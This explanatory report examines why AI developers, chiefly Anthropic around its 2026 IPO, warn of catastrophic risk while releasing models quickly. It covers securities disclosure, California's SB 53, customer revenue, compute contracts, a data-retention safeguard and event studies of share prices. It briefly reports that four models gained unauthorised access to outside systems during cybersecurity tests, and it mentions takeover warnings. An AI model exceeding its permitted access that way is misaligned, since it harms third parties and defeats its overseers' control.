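# Why AI companies warn of severe risk while speeding up deployment: markets, customers and disclosure

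## The companies, their audiences and the channels in which they speak about risk

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known in the United States. Leaders and employees of several of these companies have said publicly that AI could lead to mass casualties, very large economic damage or a loss of human control. Severe risk means the possibility that an AI system contributes to any of these outcomes. The same companies keep releasing stronger models, and two of them first reached the stock market in 2026.

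Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is the clearest example. On 26 October 2026 it published its prospectus (Form S-1), which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. Nearly a third of the 335 pages covered risks, including the prospect that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Twenty-four days later Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The stock opened on the Nasdaq 34 percent higher, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

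David Hsu, who teaches technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI while conceding that capability could outrun safety. US law partly explains this concession, because it obliges a company to tell buyers what could make the investment lose value, in passages known as risk factors. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out that long lists of risk factors are common. A company whose own staff talk about human extinction would take a legal risk by leaving the subject out. But securities rules did not require Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that estimate alongside the filing. Such voluntary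 estimates, from Amodei and others, are harder to explain than the legal disclosures.

### Who the companies are and who owns them

Google (through its parent, Alphabet), Meta and Microsoft went public long before they built large AI models, and their investors buy AI together with advertising, cloud computing and software. The frontier models that Microsoft sells and finances for other companies matter at least as much to its role as its own models do. xAI, which develops the Grok models, belongs to the rocket company SpaceX (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). SpaceX was due to list on 11 June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). Its $75 billion offering was a record at the time (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*).

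Anthropic is the first publicly traded company whose shares are almost entirely a bet on frontier models. Khaleej Times called it the world's first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only in that sense, since Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are also publicly traded and develop frontier models. A warning of severe risk from Anthropic therefore concerns nearly everything the company sells, while one in an Alphabet filing concerns one of several lines of business.

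OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was still private in early December 2026. It expected news of its confidential draft prospectus to leak, so it announced on 8 June that it had submitted one to the SEC, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). The company had planned to list in 2026 but now aims for the first half of 2027, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). A Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), put its latest valuation at $1.25 trillion and described investors as increasingly worried about its finances. As long as the draft stays confidential, outsiders cannot compare OpenAI's risk factors with Anthropic's and have to rely on essays, interviews,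 launches and technical reports to compare the two companies.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, an unusual legal form that requires its directors to weigh shareholders' interests against its stated mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would discount the stock for that reason. Delaware law also requires such a corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, which gives Anthropic a further audience. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic's disclosures on this subject describe effort rather than results.

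These companies are also one another's suppliers, customers and shareholders. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms running into 2029, Hindustan Times reported. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press article on Boston 25 News, lists SpaceX and Microsoft among the few customers on which Anthropic depends for much of its revenue. Google and Microsoft both bought Anthropic stock in a $26 billion private placement alongside the public offering. Rivals who hear Anthropic's warnings therefore often have a financial stake in its success.

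### The channels

A safety statement is anything a company says, in any channel, about the dangers of its AI or how it handles them. The language varies greatly by channel. In June 2026, Anthropic announced its confidential draft registration statement under Rule 135 of the securities regulations, which limits such notices to a few facts, such as the kind of stock on offer, the undecided price and number of shares, and the sale's dependence on market conditions. By October, the prospectus for the same sale included a letter from the founders telling prospective shareholders that to build AI "is to harness cognition itself".

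Three legal terms bear on a company's liability for false statements. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably weigh it when deciding whether to buy or sell. Puffery is praise too vague for a court to treat as a statement of fact. The founders' description of Anthropic as "a deeply values-driven organization" would very likely count as puffery, since no test could show it to be wrong. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) highlights the filing's disclosure that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. That disclosure is a statement of fact, and many investors would want to know it. AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI, such as selling a simple rule-based program as machine learning. Exaggerated warnings about a model's dangers can come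 close to AI washing because they also overstate what the model can do.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about their management of that risk. Catastrophic risk is narrower than severe risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's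 control. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The penalty clause, printed in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Companies seldom disclose who drafts what, so the third column of the table gives the usual division of labour.

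| Channel | Main audience | Who writes it | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' essays and interviews | The public, politicians, recruits, investors | The executive, often with communications staff | Usually nothing if it is a forecast or an opinion. A false statement of fact can breach SB 53, and investors whom it misled can sue |
| Product launches | Customers, software developers, the press | Product and marketing staff | Puffery costs nothing. A false factual claim can lead to a consumer-protection case, a dispute with customers or a suit by investors |
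| System cards (reports on a model's tests and risks, published with the model) | Researchers, customers' security teams, regulators | The staff who tested the model, with legal review | Up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 |
| Safety frameworks (policies on which capabilities trigger which safeguards) | Regulators, policy researchers, large customers | Safety and policy staff, with senior approval | Up to $1 million per violation, and the same for a large developer that fails to follow its own framework |
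| Securities filings | Investors and their advisers | Finance staff and lawyers; officers and directors sign | Investors can sue the company and, over a prospectus, the signatories and the underwriting banks. The SEC can bring its own case |
| Reports to governments | Officials, mostly in confidence | Legal, policy and safety staff | Up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, though outsiders have little chance to spot the error |

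The sums in the last column differ widely. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, so the maximum Californian penalty for one violation equals about sixteen minutes of its sales. Investors who buy shares relying on a false prospectus can claim up to the price they paid, which totalled about $81 billion in Anthropic's offering. According to the California State Assembly's staff analysis, amendments to the bill lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false statements made in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

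The channels differ in who writes and reviews the text. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), which is otherwise mostly satire, mentions that the law firm Wilson Sonsini worked on Anthropic's listing and that Cooley and Wachtell worked on OpenAI's. A chief executive's essay goes through no comparable legal review, and an employee's post may go through no review at all. Employees do not fit the table well because they speak for themselves, but their words reach the same newspapers and investors.

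Heavier liability could also lead companies to say less about risk. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, in interviews as well as on their websites. The worry is reasonable for voluntary statements but weaker for system cards and safety frameworks, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and to summarise their risk assessments with each new frontier model. The good-faith exemption also protects executives who give honest and defensible estimates. So far, Anthropic at least shows little sign of avoiding the subject. In September 2026, months after the act took effect, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents able to take over the internet.

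### True, sincere, useful

Disputes about safety statements tend to confuse three questions: whether a statement is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether it benefits the company. Its truth depends on what the models can do and, for a forecast, on future events. It benefits the company if it brings in customers, capital, recruits or favourable rules. Evidence on one question does not settle the other two.

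In September 2026, a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that frontier developers were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. As quoted by The State of AI, a commentary site, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10 percent. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A salesman would be unlikely to write that last remark, which is some evidence that Hubinger was sincere. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, because people who chose the same employer for the same reasons may share the same mistakes, and no one has a track record of predicting extinction. The remark may also have helped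 Anthropic commercially. The same commentary argues that talk of existential risk has been a cheap way for the company to stand out from its competitors, and the Associated Press reporters observed that it courts business customers by stressing its concern for safety.

Whether a statement about risk is sincere is a separate question from whether it is accurate or profitable. A lawyer who copies a standard paragraph on cyberattacks into a filing may have no opinion on the subject, but the paragraph may still be accurate. An engineer can honestly report that a safeguard works and be wrong. A company can also profit from a belief it sincerely holds, so evidence that a warning helps sales doesn't show that the speaker made it up.

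Laws also differ on whether sincere belief excuses a false statement. A company that sells shares under a prospectus can owe damages for a material misstatement of fact even if everyone involved believed it. California excuses the speaker if the belief was honest and reasonable. Neither rule prohibits a true and sincere statement that benefits the speaker's business.

Four explanations are often given for why AI companies warn of severe risk while continuing to release models. The first is that the warnings are marketing, because a company that calls its model dangerous also advertises the model as powerful and itself as careful. The second is that the warnings are sincere, and company leaders believe that severe risk is real and that the world is safer if cautious people build the most capable systems first. The third is that companies that describe the danger get to help write the rules,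 and can press for ones that burden their rivals more than themselves. The fourth is that companies put the risks in writing to protect themselves legally, so that investors who later lose money cannot claim they were not told.

All four explanations could apply to the same company, but each fits some channels better than others. Legal self-protection explains risk factors well but interviews poorly. In a passage that Chakravorti quotes, Anthropic cautions investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", so its lawyers evidently see the interviews as a liability.

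## How business customers reward both safety claims and fast releases

If warnings of severe risk are marketing, they have to bring in customers. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive said that most of the company's revenue came from businesses that build Claude into their own products. OpenAI relied more on its own application, ChatGPT. Business customers spend more when a stronger model comes out, but they also want a model they can trust with confidential work, and these demands can conflict.

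### How a new model turns into revenue

Anthropic charges most customers by use. The customer's software sends text to Claude and gets text back, and Anthropic bills for both by the token, a fragment of a word. Fable 5, the strongest model Anthropic sold without vetting the buyer, cost $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received at its launch in June 2026, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Usage-based sales brought in about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, and the rest came from subscriptions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

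Revenue can therefore multiply without new contracts. By a measure in Anthropic's prospectus, reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026), customers who were already paying in September 2025 spent about nine times as much a year later. Over the same year, the number of customers worth at least $100,000 annually rose from about 950 to about 11,900.

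Spending can fall in the same way, since an unhappy customer can simply send fewer requests. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, note that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none supplied more than a tenth, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which covers the amended prospectus. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) says two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, together supplied about a fifth. Both figures can be right only if each of the two supplied close to a tenth or if the figures cover different periods. Decisions at two or three firms could therefore move quarterly results.

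Switching models is easier for customers who buy through a cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each offer models from several developers, so their customers can change models without finding a new supplier. Amazon and Google handled 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to a Reuters estimate published in Business Standard.

Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third, so quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent. After a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger thezvi attributed the slowdown mainly to the models, saying that users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 (Opus is the line below Fable), that Fable came with a data rule that troubled many firms, and that OpenAI's new model, Astra, was impressive. This is plausible, but it is one person's judgement. OpenAI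 was still preparing Astra's launch at the start of September, so Astra can have affected only the last weeks of the quarter. Growth of 144 percent a quarter could not have lasted even with perfect models. The blogger expected a recovery in the fourth quarter because of Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September.

Anthropic's prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to frontier AI development. Between June and 9 November 2026, the company released Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. New models also tend to make each task cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. A customer who switched would have to run two-thirds more tasks to spend the same amount. Revenue grows only if better models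 lead customers to hand over much more work, which so far they have done.

Launches also attract individuals, whom Anthropic's prospectus calls a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because they go on to push for Claude at work. OpenAI tries to attract developers in a similar way. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that both companies released their strongest models yet and offered developers free tools around the time of their confidential filings in June 2026. In the same fortnight, both published warnings that AI was advancing faster than regulation.

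### Computing bills that do not depend on demand

Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use. By 30 September 2026 it had committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, Financial Express reported, citing the amended prospectus. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The table lists five of the largest contracts, with terms Tom's Hardware found in the first public version of the prospectus.

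| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
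| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it fails to deliver |

Tom's Hardware estimates that these five deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. The SpaceX contract alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times. That monthly cost is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

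These bills make delay expensive, because Anthropic pays for machines as they become available, whether or not it has a new model to sell. The company warned in its prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

Anthropic created part of this pressure itself, though. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which $2.4 billion went on serving customers and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use. The company buys computing largely to build its next model, and it needs revenue from that model to cover the spending.

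The company also has enough money to wait some weeks if it thinks waiting is necessary. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the direct costs of serving customers were only 15% of revenue. It can also leave the SpaceX contract in 2027.

Google and Microsoft face less of this pressure from Claude's release dates. Anthropic owes each of them a minimum payment even if it releases nothing, and their clouds can earn money from whichever developer's model a customer picks. They also hold Anthropic stock, so a lasting setback for Anthropic would still hurt them. OpenAI's prospectus is confidential for now, but it should show whether OpenAI is under similar pressure.

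### What six weeks might cost

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose that quarterly revenue of $16.96 billion grows by 47 percent a quarter, and that a six-week delay pushes the whole growth path back by six weeks. Since a quarter has 13 weeks, the delay would divide revenue at any later date by 1.47^(6/13), or about 1.19. Revenue would then be 16 percent lower, which is $2.8 billion less in a quarter that would otherwise have brought in $16.96 billion.

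| Growth per quarter | Revenue lost to a six-week shift | On a quarter of $16.96 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 144% (Anthropic, second quarter of 2026) | 34% | $5.7 billion |
| 47% (Anthropic, third quarter of 2026) | 16% | $2.8 billion |
| 20% | 8% | $1.4 billion |
| 10% | 4% | $0.7 billion |

Delaying a release costs a frontier developer the most when its sales are growing fastest. That is likely to be just after its models have become much more capable, which may also be when caution matters most.

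For a delay to one model, 16 percent is an upper bound on the loss from timing. Pushing the whole path back assumes that existing models gain no new users, sales staff sign no customers and no new machines arrive, but the rest of the business continues during a delay. When Anthropic postponed its next training run in November 2026, Fable 5.2 had only just gone on sale. Anthropic also says that demand exceeds its computing capacity, so for some of the time a better model would only have added to the demand it couldn't meet. Its engineers might make up part of the delay later. Growth of 47 percent a quarter would also multiply revenue nearly fivefold in a year, a pace that no company of this size could sustain for long.

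The bound does not cover customers who leave for good. If a rival releases a better model during those six weeks and customers move their work to it, the loss could outlast the delay. Customers are more likely to leave if switching is easy, but easy switching would also help Anthropic win them back once its own model was ready.

### What buyers can test

Amodei has said that enterprises want controllable models. If he is right, safety work helps pay for itself. But some of what is called "safety" matters mostly to people other than the buyer.

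Buyers care about reliability, meaning that the model follows instructions, gives steady results and doesn't damage the systems it works in. They can test this on their own work, and they suffer when the model fails. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a developer describes going back to Opus 4.5 after finding that Opus 4.6 had stopped following instructions within weeks. The commentary also cites an AI director at the chipmaker AMD who went through 6,852 sessions and found that the model's median visible reasoning had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 600. These complaints come from demanding users and don't show what the average customer experienced, but they do show that a paying customer can quickly notice a fall in quality and stop using the newer model.

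Customers have much less basis for choosing an AI company by how it handles severe risk. A bank that uses Claude to check contracts gains almost nothing from a safeguard that stops a stranger from designing a pathogen with the same model, and it has no practical way to test that safeguard. Most of the benefit goes to people who are not Anthropic's customers, an effect economists call an externality. Markets usually supply too little protection of this kind because the people it protects are not the ones paying for it.

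Some safeguards serve both groups, and in those cases Amodei's claim holds up well. A model that breaks into outside systems during a test, as four of Anthropic's did, might do the same inside a customer's network. A thief who steals a company's Claude password may use it to attack others at that company's expense.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes what large buyers asked for in talks with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that counts as systemically important worldwide. Anthropic ran these talks and chose which quotations to print. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) rightly describes this as feedback from a self-selected group of large buyers, not a survey of the market.

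Eight members of a group for the security of the financial system set out their conditions for running the strongest models inside a major bank. They wanted to settle who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. These conditions all protect the bank, and none concerns whether the model could help somebody build a weapon. But the talks were about data storage, so the omission is only weak evidence of what the banks care about.

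Analysts who write for corporate buyers had similar priorities. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* named price and data retention as the two big issues that Anthropic had to address in September. Constellation sells research and advice to technology buyers and vendors, so it has a commercial interest in what it tells them, though that interest isn't tied to Anthropic alone.

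The capability that makes a model dangerous can also be what customers want, so a warning about it can also attract buyers. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* attributed Anthropic's growth to demand for coding and, more recently, to Mythos, a model that had found more than 10,000 software flaws unknown to the programs' makers. Anthropic limits Mythos to vetted organisations because of the harm others could do with it. A bank that hears this has a good reason to want access before attackers get something similar. The payments company FIS, for example, tests Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems. The Next Web gives no figure for Mythos's revenue, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

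### The thirty-day rule

In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a safeguard that protected outsiders but gave some business customers less privacy. Many businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic discarded their prompts and Claude's answers after processing them. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping both for 30 days, and Forrester reported that the new rule overrode existing agreements. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

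The reason was sound, because a skilled attacker can split a job across many sessions and accounts so that each request looks innocent and the pattern is visible only in the stored history. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic never argued that 30 days in particular was necessary.

Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as Metz quotes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, according to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, and banks, healthcare providers and law firms found they could not adopt them. In August OpenAI announced a system that would monitor for misuse without keeping customers' data. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention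 policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that this was the competition Anthropic had feared.

Less than a month later Anthropic gave way and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with an early version planned for 23 November. Customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but they can keep it in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds something suspicious, the customer gets an alert with details and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot see the data behind it, Metz reported.

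This design may keep much of the protection, because a company whose password has been stolen wants to catch the thief and has staff who can lawfully read the records. It looks weaker when the culprit is the customer or a senior person there, because the customer reviews its own alerts. An attack spread across several companies could also be harder to detect, because its traces would be in separate data stores.

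The transition is harder to defend. From September until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with no data retention. In the same announcement, it maintained that effective detection "requires storing data for a meaningful period of time". Its customers objected to an outside company holding and reading their data, not to monitoring itself, and Anthropic said most of them understood the reasons for it. A rival was ready to offer them an alternative. Anthropic then accepted a temporary gap in a safeguard against cyberattacks on third parties to keep its customers.

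Fable's filters are another source of friction. Anthropic can block questions about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. It says this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Most firms will hardly notice, but the blocked questions may be a biotechnology or security company's main reason to buy the model. In September, according to Willing, Anthropic said it was responding to customers on "price, data retention, and safeguards."

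### The Pentagon and other lost sales

The Pentagon, a large customer, asked Anthropic to drop terms that forbid using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and Anthropic refused. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. The president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

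Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March. One court found it unlawful, but an appeals court denied Anthropic a stay in April. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation 2–1 and rejected Anthropic's claims that it violated free speech and due process. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Financial Express.

Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic told investors it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from these events. Government contracts supplied less than 2 percent of its revenue, so the greater danger is that commercial customers and partners also stay away. The figures so far show no mass departure. Revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, although it might have grown faster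 without the dispute.

The refusal is better evidence of conviction than an essay about risk, because Anthropic held to its terms and lost the customer. But the lost business was small relative to Anthropic's revenue, and a similar demand from Microsoft would have been a harder test. The dispute was also about what a customer may do with a model, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would hold back a release that its customers were waiting for.

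The government can also interrupt sales to everyone else. In June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. A company that charges by use earns nothing from a model while it is off. The department later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic warned investors that this could happen again.

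Amodei has pointed to other sales and advantages that Anthropic gave up. In a reply to a critic, he listed strict filtering of biology questions, the delayed release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China, along with the clash with the Pentagon. The blogger thezvi, who discusses the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that Anthropic had given up a good deal but thought that other considerations had forced several of these choices.

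## How share prices respond to AI initiatives

Managers of a listed company answer to shareholders as well as customers, and most own shares or options themselves. If the share price reliably rose when a company announced something about AI, they would have a financial reason to announce early and often, whatever they thought of the risks. Economists can test whether prices respond this way because share prices and announcement dates are public.

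Anthropic listed too recently for anyone to test how its share price responds to AI initiatives, and OpenAI is still private, so most of the evidence concerns companies that use AI, supply its hardware or stand to lose business to it.

### The event study

The usual test is an event study, a method that estimates how much of a share-price move is due to one piece of news. Shares move every day for other reasons, so researchers first need to know what the share would have done without the news. They take a stretch of ordinary trading beforehand, often 100 to 200 days, and estimate how the share normally moves with the market. This gives two numbers. Beta is how far the share tends to move when the market moves by 1 percent, and alpha is its average daily return when the market is flat. The rest is subtraction and addition:

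- expected return = alpha + beta × market return
- abnormal return = actual return − expected return
- cumulative abnormal return = the sum of the abnormal returns over the days studied

Researchers call those days the event window and count them from the day of the news, which is day 0.

Suppose a share has an alpha of 0.02 percent and a beta of 1.3, and that on the day of an AI announcement the market rises by 1 percent and the share by 4 percent. The expected return is 0.02 + 1.3 × 1 = 1.32 percent, so the abnormal return is 2.68 percent. If the share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2.5 percent on ordinary days, a move at least this large, up or down, happens on more than one day in four without any news, so the result for this single firm cannot be distinguished from noise.

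Averaging over many firms reduces the noise. If 100 independent firms make similar announcements and each firm's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2.5 percent, the standard error of their average is 2.5 / √100, or 0.25 percent. An average abnormal return of 2.68 percent is then almost eleven standard errors from zero, too far for chance to be a serious explanation.

The standard error of 0.25 percent assumes that the 100 firms' abnormal returns are independent. If all the firms react to the same event on the same day, that day's other influences will also affect all their shares. With a correlation of just 0.3 between those returns, the standard error rises to about 1.4 percent, and the same average narrowly fails the usual test of significance. Longer windows also add noise, which makes a lasting effect harder to detect than a brief one. Over 21 trading days, the standard deviation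 for one firm in this example grows to about 11.5 percent.

### Companies that announce they are adopting AI

Large European companies have on average lost a little market value when they announced AI projects. Keil, Martin and Schiereck, in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, found a statistically significant fall over three days, equal to about €88 million for a company worth €50 billion. The value of such a company changes by much more on an ordinary day. In Britain, Kurter and Bhatti, in *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, found a slight average gain that could be due to chance. Cahyadhi (2026), in *Pengaruh Pengumuman Investasi Artificial Intelligence Terhadap Nilai Pasar Perusahaan*, a thesis from Indonesia, also found no significant average effect.

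The exception is mainland China, where an undergraduate thesis, *Impact of AI Adoption Announcements on Stock Returns in the Chinese Market* (Chen, 2026), found a large average gain in the first week.

| Study | Announcements | Period | Average cumulative abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keil and colleagues | 526, by companies in the STOXX Europe 600 | 2015–2024 | −0.176% over three days |
| Kurter and Bhatti | 138, by companies in the FTSE 100 | 2019–2023 | Slightly positive, not significant |
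| Cahyadhi | 107, by companies listed in Indonesia | 2019–2025 | Not significant |
| Chen | 104, by companies listed in mainland China | February–August 2025 | +4.4% from day 0 to day 5; +2.3% from day 0 to day 20, not significant |

A statistically insignificant result does not prove that the effect is zero. If a large British company's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.2 percent, a study of 138 announcements can detect a three-day effect only if it is larger than about 0.35 percent. Such a study would miss an effect as small as the European one. The British and Indonesian results still make a large average gain unlikely.

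The Chinese average of 4.4 percent is also misleading because a few very large gains produced most of it. The median firm gained 0.5 percent, and a quarter of the firms lost 2.5 percent or more. The gain also began before the announcement, with cumulative returns climbing over the preceding five trading days. Word may have leaked, or companies may have chosen to announce while their shares were already rising. Chen found that a general rise in AI shares did not explain the results, but this does not rule out either possibility.

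Whether the gain lasted depends on how one calculates the expected return. The formula above, which uses only the market as a benchmark, gives a statistically significant gain of 4.1 percent after 20 days. A version that also allows for the usual differences in returns between small and large companies, and between cheap and expensive ones, gives 2.3 percent, which is not statistically significant. An effect that depends on this choice is a poor basis for disclosure policy. The period was also unusual because it began just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model and set off a wave of enthusiasm for AI in China.

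### New models and the firms exposed to them

A model release changes the prospects of many companies besides the developer. The broadest study of this is *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026). It uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use. For every US-listed company, it estimates how closely the share price followed growth in that use over the previous 13 weeks. It then compares the fifth of companies whose prices followed that growth most closely with the fifth whose prices followed it least.

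The sample covers 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and share prices from March 2024 to March 2026. The most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7 percent from the release day to five trading days later. The gap falls to 0.9 percent after adjusting for known patterns in share returns, such as momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. The adjusted figure is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than economists normally accept. Share prices responded more weakly to 36 releases by smaller developers.

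The unadjusted gap reaches about 3.5 percent when measured from five days before a release to ten days after, so a good part of it falls outside the week that starts with the release. Some of the rise came before the release, as one would expect if investors often know that a model is coming. The exposed companies also outperformed by 0.34 percent a week in weeks when no frontier developer released anything, compared with 0.60 percent over all weeks, so releases evidently speed up a repricing that happens anyway.

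These figures do not measure what a release is worth to Google's or Meta's own shareholders. The company with the highest exposure in the S&P 500 is AppLovin, which sells advertising software for mobile apps. The chipmaker AMD is among those with the most negative exposure, and the average for high-technology companies is close to zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek had no listed shares during the period, and Google and Meta are so large that a successful model might move their share prices by less than they normally vary in a day.

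Studies of single releases find effects in the same direction, but their evidence is weaker. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, sorted companies by how much managers and analysts talked about AI on conference calls. In the ten trading days after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, shares of the companies with the most AI talk outperformed those with the least by 1.49 percent. An earlier study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, cited by Borri and colleagues, put the gain after the same launch at about 5 percent, but it sorted companies by how many of their workers' tasks AI could do. Estimates for the same event can thus differ by a factor of three depending on how "exposure" is measured. Each study also covers many companies but only one event, since all the companies were reacting to the same launch.

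Shen also found that the AI-focused companies lost 1.84 percent relative to the others after President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023. Small companies accounted for most of the gains after ChatGPT, while the losses after the order came mostly from large ones. If this holds more widely, small firms stand to gain more from new models, and large firms stand to lose more from regulation.

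*OpenAI's technological announcements*, by Chou, Chen and He, found that AI-related shares in Taiwan, where much of the world's AI hardware is made, did better than those of similar companies after OpenAI made announcements. The gap was larger when measured over longer periods. This is consistent with investors taking time to work out what a new model means, though other good news about AI in the same weeks would also widen the gap.

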